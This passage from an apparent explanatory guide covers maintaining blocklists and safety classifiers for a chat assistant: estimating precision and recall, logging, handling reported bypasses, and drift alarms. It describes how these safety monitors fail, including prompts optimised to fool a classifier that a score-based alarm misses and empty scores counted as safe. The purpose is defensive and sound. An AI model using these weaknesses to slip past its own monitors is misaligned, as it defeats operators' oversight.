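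Neither stability nor diversity measures the quality of a list. High stability could come from a good list facing the same abuse every year, or from an abandoned list that catches only old items. Diversity near zero could mean that abusers have stopped inventing new terms, or that the operator has stopped finding them. Both scores can also change without any edit to the list, because they depend on what it caught rather than what it contains. They are most useful when a sudden change prompts a closer look.

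### When a rule matches less often

Suppose the shop's rule against "Sunbird", the rival's kettle, matched 400 messages in March and 100 in June. Customers may have lost interest in the kettle, or they may have started calling it something else. The count is the same either way, but in the second case the rule needs replacing.

For adverts, Snyder and colleagues could tell these explanations apart because they compared the contents of files as well as their addresses. If a blocked file later appeared unchanged at an address the rule didn't match, the advertiser had moved it. Besides the 1,612 moves to other domains described earlier, they found 176 cases in which the advertiser had removed the image's dimensions from the address, 84 in which the file had moved to the website's own domain, and 73 in which words such as "ads" had disappeared from the address.

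Messages rarely reappear word for word, so the shop has to compare topics. It could count the messages about kettles that the list let through each month and read a sample of them. If questions about all kettles fell by three quarters, the drop in matches probably reflects lower demand. If they stayed level and more of them now describe the Sunbird without naming it, the rule is missing messages it was meant to catch.

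A technical fault can also reduce the count. In one round of tests with imitation phishing sites, Oest and colleagues found that browser blocklists blocked fewer sites than before, apparently because PayPal's own phishing detector had stopped working properly. PayPal fixed the detector after they reported it. An operator can check for faults the same way, by sending a few harmless test messages containing listed terms through the live product every day. If the list stops blocking them, the cause is a fault in the system, not a change in what customers send.

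### A monthly review

Suppose a list blocks 12,000 messages in a month and lets two million through. Reviewers read a random 300 of the blocked messages and decide that 240 were blocked correctly. The estimated precision is therefore 80%, with a Wilson interval of 75% to 84%. That implies about 9,600 correct blocks and 2,400 wrong ones. If 45 users successfully appealed, their appeals identified less than 2% of the wrong blocks.

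The reviewers also read a random 10,000 of the messages that the list let through, and find four harmful ones. At that rate, about 800 of the two million were harmful, so:

recall = 9,600 / (9,600 + 800) = 92%

This estimate depends on only four harmful messages, a count consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average of 1.1 to 10.2 per 10,000. The list may have missed between about 220 and 2,050 messages, which puts recall between 82% and 98%. Including the uncertainty in precision would widen that range by only about a percentage point, so the reviewers should spend any extra time on messages the list let through.

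Monthly changes in recall are easy to misread for the same reason. If next month's sample contains eight harmful messages instead of four, estimated recall drops to 86%. Even if nothing had changed, two months would differ by at least that much about 39% of the time. Combining three months, with 12 harmful messages among 30,000, narrows the range for recall to about 87% to 96%.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter when harmful messages are this rare. A reviewer who wrongly labels one in 2,000 harmless messages as harmful would add about five false positives in the sample, more than the four harmful messages found. A second person should therefore check every message labelled harmful.

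A second classifier can help reviewers find more bypasses. Suppose it marks 20,000 of the two million messages as suspicious. The reviewers read 2,000 of those and 8,000 of the rest, and find 60 harmful messages in the suspicious group and one in the other. They now have 61 examples to learn from instead of four. The total is still uncertain because the one message from the larger group represents about 250, and the true number there could be from a few to about 1,400. The reviewers also have to scale up the two groups separately. If they applied the combined rate of 61 in 10,000 to all two million messages, they would estimate that the list had missed more than 12,000.

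The sample of blocked messages is most useful when the log shows which rule caused each block. Suppose one rule caused 50 of the 300 sampled blocks, and 45 of those were wrong. Removing it would raise precision from 80% to 94% (235 of 250). Unless other rules match the same messages, it would also let through about 200 more harmful messages a month and reduce estimated recall from 92% to 90%. Whether to remove the rule depends on what it is for, but narrowing it instead may avoid most of the loss in recall.

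### Logging and testing changes

For every block, the log should record each rule that matched, the version of the list, and the result of any appeal. It should also record when a check fails to return a verdict, since a missing score can be mistaken for a harmless one. In an extreme case from *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), three reasoning models used to score prompts returned no valid scores for 100 prompts when each response was limited to 16 tokens, because they used all the tokens on hidden reasoning. With a limit of 500 tokens, they scored at least 99. If the software treats an empty response as safe, a limit that is too low lets every prompt through without an error message.

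A new rule should run for a while without blocking anything, as the EasyList rules did in Snyder and colleagues' study. An operator can also run a proposed rule on last month's messages to see what it would have blocked. If it matches 500 messages that the list let through, and 30 of a random sample of 100 are harmless, the rule needs narrowing before it starts blocking messages.

The trial should have an end date, because many websites that tried a script allowlist in test mode never enforced it. Some rules are too urgent for a trial. If a scam link is already reaching users, the operator should block it at once and review the matches the next day.

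After every change, the operator should rerun a fixed test of messages that the list should block and messages it should let through. Each confirmed bypass and each successful appeal becomes a new test item. The operator should score new items separately at first, so that results stay comparable with earlier ones. A perfect score shows only that old faults haven't come back, so the monthly sample is still needed to find new ones.

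The test should also run on a schedule, because parts of the system that the operator doesn't control can change. Oest and colleagues found that the link shortener bit.ly had become worse at blocking links to malicious sites. They also found that mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Opera consistently blocked fewer phishing sites than the desktop versions. A chatbot's website, phone app and API may differ in the same way, so the test has to cover all three.

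### Retiring rules with a way back

Removing unused rules makes a list easier to review, but some of them will be needed again. Snyder and colleagues designed a system that keeps them in reserve. Their modified ad blocker checked each request against 3,259 rules that had recently matched something, and let the request go ahead if none applied. It then checked that request against the other 35,873 rules in the background. If one of those rules matched, the system moved it to the active group, where it could block the next such request.

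In a test on 10,000 websites, 186 rules moved back this way. The system let through 138 requests that the full list would have blocked, less than 1% of the total. Snyder and colleagues found this acceptable for adverts, where a reserve rule usually lets one advert through before it starts working again.

For a language model, the equivalent is to switch a dead rule to logging only. A person should look at the first new match before the rule starts blocking again, because the word may have gained a harmless meaning. If the shop now sells Sunbird garden chairs, automatically restoring the old kettle rule would block customers who ask about them. Rules against something very serious should stay active even if they haven't matched for years, because one missed message could do more harm than all the time spent reviewing the rule.

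Exception rules, which cancel a block, need the same care. In one of Snyder and colleagues' trials, a list cut down to its recently used rules blocked slightly more requests than the full list, which they attribute to missing exceptions. Deleting an old exception may bring back the false alarms it was written to prevent.

### From a reported bypass to a trained filter

Each newly reported bypass should have a deadline that depends on the possible harm and on how quickly the item will go out of use. Browser blocklists took one to three hours on average to block a scam link after a report, which is a rough guide for such links. Oest and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that even a delay this short can mean up to 20% more victims. A chat assistant's operator might therefore aim to block a reported scam link within an hour and a rival's new product name by the next working day.

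The operator should record when each report arrived, when someone confirmed it and when the block took effect. If confirmation causes most of the delay, better reports may help more than applying blocks faster. Oest and colleagues found that reports with evidence such as a screenshot could speed up the blocking of sites that hide from automated checks. For a chatbot, the useful evidence is the full conversation, the time and the product version, because the model may answer differently when a reviewer repeats the request. The operator should also track the age of the oldest unresolved report, because the average resolution time leaves out reports that are still open.

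Each new entry covers only one wording. When reviewers add a fifth spelling of the same word, or a new phrase for the same request every week, they should pass the examples to whoever trains the classifier. Li and colleagues point out that lists can be used to label training data, and that accuracy then matters more than coverage. If a list has 80% precision, a fifth of the messages it blocks would enter the training data with the wrong label, so the operator should use only those that a person has checked.

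A classifier trained only on blocked messages would learn little beyond the words already on the list. The training data should also include bypasses from the monthly sample, which show how people express the same thing without those words, and harmless messages from successful appeals. The old list entries should stay until the new classifier catches their examples in the fixed test without increasing the number of harmless messages blocked. Weekly retraining worked well on the 2023 jailbreak data when the detector started with enough correct labels.

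### Automatic drift alarms

A monthly review can be several weeks late in noticing that traffic has changed. Leong tested an alarm that watches a classifier's scores and needs no human labels. It compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from a period of normal traffic. For every possible score s, it calculates the share of scores at or below s in each group, and takes the largest difference:

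D = largest value of |recent share at or below s − normal share at or below s|

If 90% of the normal scores were below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. To set the alarm's threshold for D, Leong ran the alarm on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and chose a level that about 3% of those values exceeded.

Leong then ran 800 tests on four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of the tests, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off in a matching run without a change. The alarm also went off in all the other tests, but it did so too early, in the run without a change, or both. With the shorter window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change.

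This was an easy test, because the traffic switched all at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only a fixed share of the traffic changed, that share had to be at least 20% before the alarm caught 80% of cases. In the monthly review above, the harmful messages that got through made up 0.04% of the traffic, and even if they became ten times as common, the alarm would almost certainly not go off. Two other statistical methods detected a change in 4% of the simulated traffic after about 900 messages, but one of them gave contradictory results on more varied harmless traffic.

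The alarm is also poor at detecting attacks that fool the classifier, because those attacks receive the same low scores as harmless messages. When Leong used 22 prompts optimised to fool one classifier, the alarm based on that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

Comparing the scores of two classifiers worked better. In another experiment, a similar attack left 49 harmful prompts with low scores from the targeted classifier. Comparing those scores with Llama Guard's revealed 37 of the prompts, and comparing them with another classifier's revealed 46. The cut-off also flagged about 5% of ordinary prompts, which would be 100,000 of the two million messages, so an operator would have to use a stricter cut-off or read only a sample of the flagged messages. An attacker who can optimise against both classifiers may defeat the comparison.

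An alarm set using traffic unlike the product's own will often go off on harmless messages. Leong tested one classifier on a mixture of harmless sources, including creative writing and long conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the alarm using traffic from the same mixture. An operator should therefore set the alarm using the product's own recent messages, and reset it after launching in a new country or adding a feature.

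### Where automatic recalibration fell short

Leong also tried to correct the classifiers automatically after an alarm, using a method called conformal prediction. For each message, the method produces a set of possible labels ("safe", "unsafe", both or neither) intended to include the right one 90% of the time. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system doesn't classify the message, and a person could review it. To adapt to new traffic, the method gives more weight to old labelled messages that resemble the new ones.

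This failed for three of the four classifiers. The program that measured resemblance separated the old messages from the new ones perfectly, so it gave every old message the same minimum weight, and the correction did almost nothing, without producing an error message. When jailbreaks replaced the normal traffic, Llama Guard's sets included the right label 54% of the time, and the correction raised that to about 56%. The fourth classifier improved much more on paraphrased requests, from 39.5% to 78.5%, but fell short of 90%.

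Reducing each message's internal representation from thousands of numbers to 32 before measuring resemblance helped a lot. Llama Guard reached 88.5% and ShieldGemma 89.5%, though Leong measured this improvement only for jailbreaks. All the old labelled messages were harmless and nearly all the new ones were harmful, a kind of change the method isn't designed to correct. Leong also didn't measure how often the system declined to decide, and a system can include the right label almost every time by answering "both" and leaving the decision to reviewers.

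After an alarm, an operator is therefore better off having people label a few hundred recent messages. If ordinary users have started writing about something new, the operator should update the threshold or the harmless training examples. If the messages are attacks, the operator should add them to the fixed test and also add a new rule or new training data. If neither ordinary use nor the attacks have changed much, the operator should check whether the provider has updated the classifier.
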